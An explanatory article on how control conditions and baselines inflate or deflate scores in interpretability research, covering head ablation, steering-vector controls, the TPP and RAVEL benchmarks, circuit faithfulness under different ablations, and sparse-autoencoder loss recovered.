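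Researchers use two kinds of control. One is an off-target task. For example, after removing components that seem to handle copying, they test arithmetic to see whether the damage spreads to other abilities. The other is a component control, where they remove different components instead and test copying again to see whether the chosen components matter more than others would. An off-target task is too easy a comparison when the model already fails it before the ablation, and so is a component control when the other components do almost nothing.

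### An arithmetic test the model already fails

Huang used both kinds of control on GPT-2 small. The components were attention heads, which move information between words. This model has 144 of them. In the copying task, the model was given four random words, then the first three again, and had to produce the fourth. The off-target task was adding two numbers from 1 to 20.

GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, so ablating heads could not lower its accuracy on them. Specificity measured by accuracy would therefore have equalled the full drop in copying accuracy, and heads that every task depends on would have looked as specific as heads that only copying uses.

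Huang instead measured how much each ablation lowered the log-probability of the right answer. Huang ablated each head in turn on 100 copying examples, selected the five with the largest effects, and tested those on 100 new examples. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, so the probability of the right answer typically fell by about a third. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads and with 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads. None of these sets had as large an effect, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest possible with 1,000 draws.

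The evidence for specificity was much less convincing. The selected heads scored 0.139 nats, and about 8% of the random sets scored at least as high (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to report one larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, the effect on copying was again larger for the selected heads than for both sets of control heads (p = 0.001 each), but specificity fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

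Huang repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, where the selected heads did pass the specificity test. Losses and specificities in the table are in nats, and the arithmetic losses are derived by subtracting specificity from the copying loss.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying accuracy | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Arithmetic accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Copying loss, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
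| Copying loss, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Copying loss, heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Arithmetic loss, selected heads | 0.273 | 0.094 |
| Specificity, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Specificity, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for specificity | 0.078 | 0.001 |

The damage to arithmetic was two-thirds as large as the damage to copying on GPT-2 small, but only about a sixth as large on DistilGPT2. This difference could not have been measured with accuracy, because both models score 0.0% on arithmetic.

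The result for GPT-2 small doesn't prove that its heads are general-purpose. Heads vary in their effects on both copying and arithmetic, so subtracting one effect from the other widens the range of scores that random sets produce. The middle 90% of random sets ran from −0.033 to 0.113 nats for the copying loss and from −0.130 to 0.163 for specificity, which is twice as wide. This makes it harder for a set of heads to stand out from random sets on specificity. However, the larger run, which should have been more precise, gave an estimate closer to zero.

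Arithmetic is still a poor control task when it is scored by log-probability. GPT-2 small typically gives the correct sum a probability of about 0.06%, and an ablation could change that figure without affecting any ability to add. If removing a head made numbers more likely in general, the correct sum would become more likely too. The control's loss would then be negative, making specificity higher than the copying loss. A task that the model can do would be a more informative control, but Huang tried only arithmetic.

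### An ablation in the wrong place

Both controls depend on the researcher having removed the intended component. In GPT-2, each attention head computes its own output. The model then joins these outputs end to end and mixes them with a single projection. To ablate one head, a researcher has to zero its part of the joined outputs before the projection. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice of the same size after the projection, when every head has already contributed to every part of the result.

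The two versions gave almost unrelated results. Across the 144 heads, the correlation between their effects was 0.057, and their five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five heads again did not overlap.

Neither kind of control would necessarily reveal this error. The misplaced ablation still damages some tasks more than others, so it can produce a high specificity, and repeating the mistake with random heads would keep the comparison consistent. But the scores would describe arbitrary slices of the mixed output instead of heads, so Huang added automatic tests that check exactly which numbers the code sets to zero.

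### Why random heads are an easy comparison

Most heads contribute little to any one task. If ablating the selected heads hurts copying more than ablating a random set does, this therefore shows that the selected heads matter for copying, but heads that matter for every task would also pass this test.

A control ablation should at least remove as many components as the target ablation, since removing fifty heads will usually do more harm than removing five. Matching the layer also helps, because a head's position affects how much depends on it. Of Huang's five heads in GPT-2 small, four were in the first two layers, where damage can affect every later layer. Ablating control heads from the same layers did 0.051 nats of damage on average, against 0.029 for heads from any layer.

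On DistilGPT2 the order was reversed, with 0.054 for the same layers and 0.080 for random heads. But Huang's random sets, unlike the layer-matched sets, could include the selected heads. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the five selected heads account for about half of the random average in both models. Without them, random heads would average about 0.015 nats on GPT-2 small and 0.042 on DistilGPT2. Layer matching therefore made the comparison harder on both models, though not nearly enough to cast doubt on the effect on copying.

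### Random directions and equal norms

The same problem arises when researchers steer a model by adding a vector to its activations to change its behaviour. The usual control is a random vector with the same norm, or length, which rules out the possibility that any vector of that size would have had the same effect.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) used this control for a direction that makes models decline to answer. Random directions produced no clear change as the push got stronger, and the paper concluded that the effect came from the vector's specific orientation. The control does rule out size as the explanation. But the cosine between the random directions and the real one was about 0 ± 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d, so a spread of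 0.02 is what you would expect with 2,500 dimensions. Nearly every random vector will be close to a right angle with the abstention direction and with every other meaningful direction. A vector for a related concept, such as uncertainty or politeness, would be a much harder comparison.

A control can also be too similar to the target. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested directions built in the same way as the real one but with randomised signs. About a quarter of these had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction, and the closer they were to it, the stronger their effect. All those with a stronger effect than the real direction's average had a cosine above 0.80. Subtracting such a control's effect removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure, so the difference is too small. Completely random directions, by contrast, are too unlike the target.

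Equal norms don't guarantee equal disruption either. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) pushed models between Chinese and English and found that random vectors of the same norm also moved some larger Qwen models substantially towards English. Part of the shift seen when pushing towards English may therefore be how these models respond to any disturbance, so subtracting the random result is the right correction.

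In some models, random vectors clearly reduce accuracy. Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, studied models that answer questions about images. Zhou used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Amplifying two sets of task-related features together reduced accuracy. Adding random vectors with the same norm as this combined change also reduced accuracy, by a similar amount on every task. Unlike the combined features, the random vectors did not make the model describe objects that weren't there.

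A random control that does harm makes a test stricter when the target effect is a loss, as in Huang's study, because it shrinks the difference between target and control, but it makes the test easier when the target effect is a gain, because it enlarges that difference. In Zhou's other results, amplifying one of the two feature sets alone raised accuracy by 1.03 points. When Zhou shuffled which features belonged to the set and kept the norm the same, accuracy fell by 0.77 points. Subtracting gives an advantage of 1.80 points, but 0.77 of that comes from harm done by the control.

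The shuffled features also changed 15.41% of the model's answers, compared with 10.97% for the real ones, so the control was more disruptive despite having the same norm. The accuracy changes were about as large as the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.7 points for the real features and 1.0 for the shuffled ones), and on separate test images the real features gained only 0.37 points. The gain over the unmodified model is the better guide to whether amplifying the features helps.

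A stricter control matches the disruption itself. Luo and colleagues choose control directions with the same off-target KL divergence as the real one, meaning they change the model's output on unrelated material by the same amount. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used this control alongside random vectors of equal norm and directions built from shuffled labels. Across four models and seven behaviours, the real steering directions clearly beat all three controls. This is good evidence that the behavioural effects don't come from general disruption, since the KL-matched directions are about as disruptive as the real ones.

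High specificity doesn't show that the steering is harmless. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning within a fixed limit, and some of these settings still damaged abilities that the benchmarks didn't cover. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the features they studied typically responded to a single concept, but steering with one often affected many concepts. A researcher who checks only one off-target task can therefore get high specificity by luck, or by choosing a task that the intervention doesn't affect.

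### Targeted probe perturbation

Some benchmarks build specificity into their scores. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, created one to compare sparse autoencoders, with a score called targeted probe perturbation, or TPP. It tests whether an autoencoder gives each concept its own features:

1. Take texts from several classes, such as biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, and train one probe to recognise each class.
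2. For each class, find the N features that contribute most to its probe.
3. Set those features to zero and measure the accuracy of every probe again.
4. Subtract the average loss of the other classes' probes from the average loss of the class's own probe.

If A<sub>j</sub> is the accuracy of the probe for class j, and A<sub>i,j</sub> is its accuracy after removing the features for class i, then

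TPP = mean<sub>i=j</sub>(A<sub>j</sub> − A<sub>i,j</sub>) − mean<sub>i≠j</sub>(A<sub>j</sub> − A<sub>i,j</sub>)

The paper's formula has the terms in each bracket the other way round, which would make good results negative, but its reported scores are positive.

TPP has some protection against insensitive controls, because every probe is the target once and a control the rest of the time. Suppose a probe's accuracy is h points above chance. If removing a class's features destroys a share a of its own probe's advantage over chance and a share b of every other probe's, TPP equals (a − b) times the average h. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the score is 16 points when the average h is 40, and 4 points when it is 10. Weak probes therefore lower the score, since they limit how far the targets can fall as much as they limit the controls. Choosing classes with little in common could still raise it, because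 removing one class's features would then barely affect the other probes. SAEBench uses the same classes for every autoencoder, so this doesn't affect comparisons between them.

This calculation assumes that the shares a and b stay the same, and they may not. Karvonen and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a language model with random weights, and these got higher TPP scores than autoencoders trained on the finished model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP across models, because probes on the random model start from much lower accuracy. A lower start by itself would reduce the highest possible score, so something else must have changed. Weak probes may classify many texts by a narrow margin, so that removing a few features makes the probes misclassify more of them. Or the finished model may store the same information in many features, so that enough remains after a few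 are removed.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested TPP on deliberately broken autoencoders. One had shuffled directions for its features to write to, and another had random weights. With N = 10, they scored 0.004 and 0.002, while the intact autoencoder scored 0.046. Breaking the autoencoder therefore doesn't raise TPP, because the features no longer affect their own probe and there is no target loss to subtract from.

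TPP did much worse at ranking autoencoders that work. With N at 50 or more, it fell during training for every autoencoder Chanin tested. On synthetic data that Chanin built with known true features, TPP with N = 10 had a correlation of −0.03 with how closely an autoencoder's features matched the true ones, and −0.69 with how accurately they switched on and off. TPP is also noisy at N = 10, where repeated runs on one autoencoder averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP.

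The fall in TPP during training could mean that each class's own probe lost less accuracy, or that the other probes lost more. If a concept's information spreads over more features as training continues, removing a fixed number of features would hurt its own probe less. If features become shared between classes, removing them would hurt the other probes more. The two explanations would call for different remedies, and TPP alone can't distinguish them.

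### Cause and isolation in RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from the GPT-2 study, tests whether researchers can change one fact in a model's activations without changing others. The benchmark covers facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. For example, researchers take the part of the activations that is supposed to encode a city's country and replace its value for Paris with its value for Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

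RAVEL has two component scores. Cause is the share of cases in which the target fact changes to the new value. Isolation is the share of cases in which the other facts stay correct. The final score is their average, which doesn't look like a difference. But if L is the share of control answers that are no longer correct, isolation is 1 − L, and

score = ½(cause + 1 − L) = ½ + ½(cause − L)

The final score is therefore half of a target-minus-control score, plus a constant. An intervention that does nothing has a cause score of about 0 and an isolation score close to 100%, so its final score is just under 50%. Several methods did no better than that. On entities not in the training data, replacing the entire activation vector scored 40.5% and a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6%, while the best method scored 60.1%.

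The table shows how different interventions can get similar scores. All results are for entities not in the training data, and the city rows average over six facts.

| Method and fact | Cause | Isolation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting individual neurons, laureates' birth years | 0.3% | 98.6% | 49.5% |
| Principal components, verbs' past tenses | 95.3% | 4.6% | 50.0% |
| Learned directions, cities | 73.0% | 51.3% | 62.1% |
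| Learned directions, also trained for isolation, cities | 57.1% | 89.8% | 73.4% |

The interventions on birth years and past tenses have averages only half a point apart, even though the first changed almost nothing and the second changed almost everything. Their component scores show the difference clearly.

Training for isolation as well as cause raised the score for cities by 11.3 points. Isolation improved by 38.5 points and cause fell by 15.9, so the whole gain came from doing less damage to the controls. The improvement is largely legitimate, because the learned directions still changed the target fact in more than half of cases. For verbs, the same training raised isolation from 51.3% to 90.2% but cut cause from 52.3% to 8.8%. The intervention had almost stopped working, yet the score fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

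An insensitive control would raise a RAVEL score, because every control answer that stays correct counts towards isolation, whatever the reason. If a model gets a fact from a part of the activations that the intervention can't reach, that fact will look perfectly isolated. Huang and colleagues avoid the floor problem by choosing entities and questions that the model answers with 94% to 97% accuracy, so the control answers have plenty of room to get worse, unlike GPT-2 small's answers to arithmetic questions.

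Some of the controls arguably ought to change. If Paris were in Japan, it would also be in Asia, but RAVEL counts a change of continent as a failure of isolation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some facts may be impossible to separate. They found country and language especially difficult, and their five supervised methods all did poorly on the same pairs of facts. For such pairs, a lower isolation score may reflect sensible connections between facts rather than an imprecise intervention.

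A broken autoencoder lowers the score, at least in the version of RAVEL that SAEBench uses. Chanin's two broken autoencoders both scored about 0.29, compared with 0.70 for the intact one and roughly 0.5 for doing nothing. This is probably because this version replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. A broken autoencoder reconstructs them badly, which spoils the control answers too. For TPP, SAEBench adds the reconstruction error back, so the same broken autoencoders do little damage and score about zero.

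## Circuit faithfulness and the choice of baseline

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and compare what is left with the full model. The formula includes the model's score for a wrong answer and often a baseline, and lowering either can raise the measured faithfulness without making the circuit a better account of the model.

### How researchers test a circuit

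The most studied circuit completes names in GPT-2 small. In a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the right next word is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". The circuit consists of nodes, which are mostly attention heads, and edges, the connections that carry one node's output to another. To test it, researchers:

1. Run the full model on many such sentences and record the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one.
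2. Run the model again, ablating every node or edge outside the circuit, and record the logit difference that remains.
3. Divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's.

If m is the logit difference, C the circuit and M the full model, then

raw faithfulness = m(C) / m(M)

At 100% faithfulness, the circuit's output favors the right name as strongly as the full model's does. Above 100%, it favors that name more strongly, and below 0%, it favors the wrong one.

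A model with everything ablated may still lean towards one of the answers, and a circuit shouldn't get credit for that. Many researchers therefore use the normalised score, with the fully ablated model, or empty circuit (∅), as the baseline:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The two formulas agree when the empty circuit has no preference. Otherwise they can give very different scores for the same circuit.

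The wrong answer is a control in both formulas. The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by the wrong answer's. Suppose the full model gives "Mary", the right answer, a probability of 40% and "John" 2%, while the circuit gives "Mary" 4% and "John" 0.1%. The ratio rises from 20 to 40, so the logit difference rises from 3.00 to 3.69 and the raw faithfulness is 123%. The circuit is one-tenth as likely as the full model to produce the right name, but it scores above 100% because the probability of the wrong name fell by a factor of 20.

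A lower score for "John" can be a legitimate result. The task is to choose between two names, and a model might do that partly by suppressing the repeated one. The problem in this example is that nearly all the probability has gone to other words, which the logit difference ignores.

The other control is the empty circuit. It appears only in the normalised formula, where it serves as the baseline, and a worse baseline raises the score of any circuit that falls short of the full model. Researchers don't usually worsen the baseline on purpose, but they set it when they choose what replaces the ablated components.

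### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value for most components, so later layers may receive combinations of inputs that never occurred in training. The model can then fail for reasons that have little to do with the missing information, which makes zero ablation a poor baseline.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes information that varies between the prompts but keeps what they share. If every prompt calls for a name, the averaged output can still cause the later layers to produce one.

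Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, usually one that differs in a crucial detail. This also keeps what the prompts share, but it adds information about the other prompt, which may point to a different answer.

Miller and colleagues compared mean and resample ablation on a task where a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With everything ablated, the model got about 33% right under mean ablation, the same as guessing. Under resample ablation it got 0%, because every replacement activation came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The published circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation but did far better under mean ablation. The researchers who found the circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the 0% doesn't contradict them, but it shows how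 much the score depends on the choice of replacement.

Resampling from a prompt with the opposite answer also changes what a normalised score means. In the empty circuit, every component takes its output from the other prompt, so the model gives that prompt's answer. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3 and the empty circuit's is −3. A circuit with no preference between the answers has a logit difference of 0, so its normalised faithfulness is (0 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.5, while its raw faithfulness is 0. The higher score is partly reasonable, because the circuit counteracts the other components' push towards the wrong answer, but it does not mean that the circuit has half of the model's ability.

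In the name-completion tests by Miller and colleagues, the replacement prompts contained three unrelated names. An empty circuit is therefore unlikely to score one of the original names much higher than the other, so the baseline should be close to zero and the two formulas should roughly agree.

### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues, who discovered the name-completion circuit, reported in 2023 that it recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They had ablated nodes, used mean ablation, and treated each position in the sentence separately. Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time:

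| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher, with a median well over 100% when positions are separate |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though the difference was significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at every position in the sentence | Lower |
| Average over more prompts in mean ablation | Higher |
| Change the order in which the names appear | Higher for one order than for the other |

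The median above 100% matters most because it comes from the version of the test that best matches how Wang and colleagues described their circuit, as a set of edges at particular positions. A score above 100% means that the parts outside the circuit were lowering the logit difference, so the circuit leaves out something that affects the model's answer.

The order of averaging and dividing also affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided. Miller and colleagues also tried dividing for each prompt and then averaging, and got substantially higher scores. Some individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

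Such figures arise when the full model barely prefers either name, so the denominator is close to zero. Suppose the full model's logit differences on three prompts are 4, 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3, 3 and 2. Averaging before dividing gives 8/8.1, or 99%. Dividing first gives 75%, 75% and 2,000%, which average to 717%. Neither average is a good summary, since the circuit was well below the model on two prompts and far above it on the third. Miller and colleagues found this kind of variation throughout the name-completion data, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

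Miller and colleagues show that different reasonable choices of method lead to different results. There is no evidence here that researchers deliberately gamed the score by trying several ablations and publishing the most flattering one. If Wang and colleagues had seen a median far above 100%, they might well have trusted their circuit less, and might have looked for different edges.

Part of the sensitivity is also legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program instead of trained. The program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge in the model carries only information about position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so a circuit needs the edge to be faithful. Resample ablation replaces it with identical information from another input, so a circuit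 doesn't need the edge. Another team had counted the edge as part of the true circuit and concluded that three automatic search methods, all of which used or approximated resampling, failed to recover the circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues judged the methods against the circuit that resampling requires, all three recovered it perfectly.

A faithfulness score means little unless the ablation method is stated, and scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used exactly the same procedure.

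### A faithfulness of 3.48

The circuit with a normalised faithfulness of 3.48 comes from Hanna and Mueller's *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They studied sentences that readers tend to misread at first, such as those beginning "After the politician signed the bill". A comma after "bill" fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, while "was" fits the reading in which "the bill" begins a new clause. The logit difference compares these two continuations.

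The circuits consisted of sparse autoencoder features instead of whole components, and included only the features with the largest estimated effects. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, the circuit for this type of sentence had 65 features. The circuit for another type had 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20. In the larger Gemma-2-2b, faithfulness was 0.23 for the first type and 0.07 for the second.

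A circuit that matches the model perfectly scores 1, so the circuit that scored 3.48 is off by 2.48. The empty circuit, which scores 0 by definition, is off by only 1.

Hanna and Mueller think the circuit probably left out many features that push towards the opposite continuation. Ablating those features widens the logit difference even if no part of the circuit works any better. When they lowered the threshold to include more features, faithfulness moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, though getting close took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma. Their formula may also have contributed, because it divides for each sentence before averaging, so a few sentences with small denominators could have had a large effect. They acknowledge that they haven't captured the whole mechanism.

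### Two scores for two purposes

Researchers have used faithfulness to find components that help a model with a task, and also to find everything that affects its answers, including components that get in the way. Mueller and colleagues argue that both aims are valid but need separate scores. Their benchmark, MIB, tests a series of circuits from each search method, keeping from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. If k is the share of edges and f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit of that size, then

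CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits do the task better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is zero when every circuit matches the full model and grows when a circuit falls short or overshoots. A method whose circuits all scored 3.48 would have a CPR of 3.48, which looks excellent, and a CMD of 2.48, which is dreadful. If its circuits all scored 0.9, it would have a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1.

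*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used both scores, recommends CPR for finding the components that make a model do well and CMD for explaining its whole algorithm. Only CMD protects against overshooting. A search method can raise its CPR by leaving out components that support the wrong answer, which is fair for CPR's purpose because those components don't help with the task.

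CMD still depends on the empty circuit, so a worse baseline makes every circuit look closer to the model. MIB uses the same replacement prompts for every method, so on a given model and task all the distances change by the same factor and the rankings stay the same. The baseline can still affect comparisons between different models or tasks.

Another weakness is that both scores give most of their weight to large circuits. MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes and joins the points with straight lines, and the line from 50% to 100% of the edges covers half of the area. A method that recovered nothing with up to 10% of the edges and everything from 20% upwards would have a CMD of 0.15, even though a circuit with a fifth of a model's edges is hardly a simple explanation. The best methods do much better on name completion, scoring between 0.01 and 0.03 depending on the model.

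### Beating random edges

Mueller and colleagues also tested random circuits, which had CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75 across eleven combinations of model and task. A series of circuits that recovers nothing at any size up to half of the edges, and everything at full size, has a CMD of 0.75. The random circuits must therefore have recovered almost nothing, even with half of the edges intact.

Most search methods easily beat the random circuits, but one did worse than them on three of the eleven combinations. That method includes an edge when one component's output closely resembles another's input, without testing whether the connection affects the answer. On name completion in Llama-3.1 8B, its CMD was 0.83, compared with 0.74 for random circuits, so some of its circuits must have exceeded the full model's score or scored the wrong answer above the right one.

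Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a similar comparison as one of several checks. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. The prompt contains six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the sixth. They compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets.

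The circuits' perfect record against the random sets is less impressive than it looks, because the random sets had little chance of winning. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the random edges from the whole model without requiring them to connect to each other. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits kept an average of 2.8% of the edges. Copying of this kind normally takes at least two attention heads in succession, so information has to cross at least three edges between input and output. A random set keeps any particular three-edge path with a probability of about 0.028³, or 1 in 46,000. The model may have many usable paths, which improves the odds, but most random sets will still lack one.

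The comparison shows that the search found something better than random edges, but not that it found the right edges or the only ones that would work. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits from Pythia-1.4b using the same kind of words, and two such circuits shared, on average, only 38.5% of their combined edges, yet both would get a perfect score on the random test.

The other checks are harder to pass. Removing only a circuit's edges from the model cut copying accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the other six. Another check started with a connected core of edges shared by all conditions, then added either the edges found only for words of a certain frequency or the same number of random edges. The frequency-specific edges raised accuracy by between 0.12 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model, while random edges contributed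 only 1–3%. The random edges' failure is stronger evidence here because they had a working circuit to join. But the frequency-specific edges helped almost as much with words of other frequencies, so they weren't really specialised.

The same random control can be almost impossible to beat if researchers ablate less. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any node that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation, and found that it inflates a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen edges. In Pythia-1.4b, 2.8% of the edges is about 2,250, and these can come from only 409 nodes, counting the input. By a rough calculation, a random set of that size includes at least one edge from about nine in ten nodes. Source-level evaluation would therefore leave most of the model running, whether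 the edges were chosen by a careful search or at random.

Random controls are more informative when they change only one thing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which Korznikov and colleagues froze part of a sparse autoencoder at its random starting values, or held it close to them, and trained the rest normally. These controls scored 0.87 on a test of how well a language model can describe the features, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On RAVEL, the benchmark for editing single facts, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. Such similar scores cast doubt on what these tests measure. The result doesn't hold for every measure, since a frozen autoencoder did markedly worse than trained ones on a test that edits the activations behind name completion.

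### Loss recovered

Researchers also use a normalised score to test how well a sparse autoencoder preserves a model's behaviour. They replace the activations at one point in the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) sets out the calculation in three runs of the model: one with the original activations, one with the reconstruction and one with zeros. If L is the prediction loss in each run, then

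loss recovered = (L<sub>zero</sub> − L<sub>reconstructed</sub>) / (L<sub>zero</sub> − L<sub>original</sub>)

This metric has the same form as normalised faithfulness, with the signs reversed because a lower loss is better. The control is the model with the autoencoder's output replaced by zeros. As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out, an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. Karvonen and colleagues use the same definition in SAEBench.

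Zeros are a bad baseline when the autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Zeroing it erases everything the model has computed so far, including the identity of the current word. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains that this raises the loss so much that even a very poor reconstruction can get a high score. Its largest autoencoder, built for GPT-4 with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of the loss. With that autoencoder in place, however, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

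Suppose a model's loss is 2 and zeroing the activations raises it to 12. An autoencoder that raises the loss to 2.18 then scores 98.2%. Measured against a weak but functioning model with a loss of 3, the same autoencoder scores 82%. Because large models need a great deal of extra training for each small reduction in loss, an increase of 0.18 can undo most of that training. Comparing losses by the computing power needed to reach them is much more informative, but it requires knowing how loss falls as models of the same kind get more training.

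A bad baseline also makes the scores of different autoencoders more similar. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one type of autoencoder for the model Qwen3-8B had a loss recovered of 0.948 after training on a budget of 5 million and 0.958 on a budget of 500 million. The score rose by only 0.01, although the larger budget removed about a fifth of the remaining loss. The score for how well a language model could describe the features rose more, from 0.687 to 0.763.

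If researchers test every autoencoder at the same point in the same model, the baseline is the same for all of them, so zero ablation doesn't change which one ranks first. But it makes differences look negligible and scores from different models or layers hard to compare. Some researchers use mean ablation instead, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that scores based on the two methods are not comparable.

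### Optimal ablation

An autoencoder that ignored its input and output the same vector every time would convey nothing about the text, but it could still score far above 0% on loss recovered. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using the best such vector as the baseline. For a component A of a model M, they replace A's output with the constant

a* = argmin<sub>a</sub> E[L(M<sub>A</sub>(X, a), M(X))]

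Here M<sub>A</sub>(X, a) is the model's output on input X when A always outputs a, and L measures how far that is from the original output. The constant a* is the one that changes the output least on average, as measured by L.

They reason that an ordinary ablation deletes information that later layers need and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. If resampling replaces "John" with "Gary", for example, later layers lose the information about John and also receive false information that the sentence is about Gary. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the component's information matters.

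Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss, so it can't do more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation. Zeros and means are themselves constants. Resampling uses many different constants, and its average loss can't be lower than the loss from the best one. All four methods remove all the information the component carried about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any additional damage from the other three entirely to spoofing.

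That damage is large. On name completion in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. A constant that carries no information about the sentence therefore recovers 88.9% of the loss from zeroing the median component. The table uses these figures to show how a 95% recovery against zero ablation would score against other baselines. It also includes counterfactual ablation, Li and Janson's term for resampling from a matched sentence with other names.

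| Baseline | Damage, relative to zero ablation | Score for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 95% |
| Resample | 63% | 92% |
| Mean | 34% | 85% |
| Counterfactual | 12% | 60% |
| Optimal | 11% | 55% |

The conversion is approximate because it combines medians, and the ratios come from single components on one narrow task. The spread could be larger or smaller for other models and tasks. Still, scores of 95% and 55% would give readers very different impressions of the same result.

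Optimal ablation gives a researcher less room to choose a bad baseline, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. Li and Janson find the constant by training, so someone who trained it poorly would get a weaker baseline and a higher score. They start training from the mean, which limits this effect.

The method also makes circuits look better, because it gives the components outside the circuit the most helpful constants available. For name-completion circuits with 1,000 edges, the remaining loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. Li and Janson conclude that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than researchers had thought. That may be right, but a trained constant can also supply part of the answer, for example by signalling to later layers that the next word should be a name. Miller and colleagues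 raised the same issue about mean ablation when they questioned whether a circuit should have to do that part by itself.

Li and Janson also support optimal ablation by using circuits that people had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the manual one for name completion and 42% less for date completion. Under the other ablations, automatic searches found circuits that were smaller than the manual ones and had 70% to 85% less loss. Since the manual circuits came from a careful study of the model, Li and Janson trust the measure under which their loss is closer to that of the best circuits. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the manual circuits are mostly right, which a faithfulness score should test.

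On MIB, Mueller and colleagues found that circuits discovered with optimal ablation did no better overall than those discovered with mean ablation, and usually worse than those discovered with counterfactual ablation. On name completion in GPT-2 small, the optimal-ablation circuits had a CMD of 0.30, against 0.03 for the counterfactual ones. This is only weak evidence against optimal ablation, because MIB also evaluates circuits with counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found the same way. Mueller and colleagues also used a procedure that takes less compute than the one Li and Janson recommend.

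### Comparing whole outputs

The simplest way to avoid both controls is to compare the circuit's output directly with the full model's. Li and Janson and Bayat Makou and colleagues do this with the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p<sub>M</sub>(w) log [p<sub>M</sub>(w) / p<sub>C</sub>(w)]

The sum is over every possible next word w, and p<sub>M</sub> and p<sub>C</sub> are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give w. The result is never negative, and it is zero only if the two probabilities match for every word.

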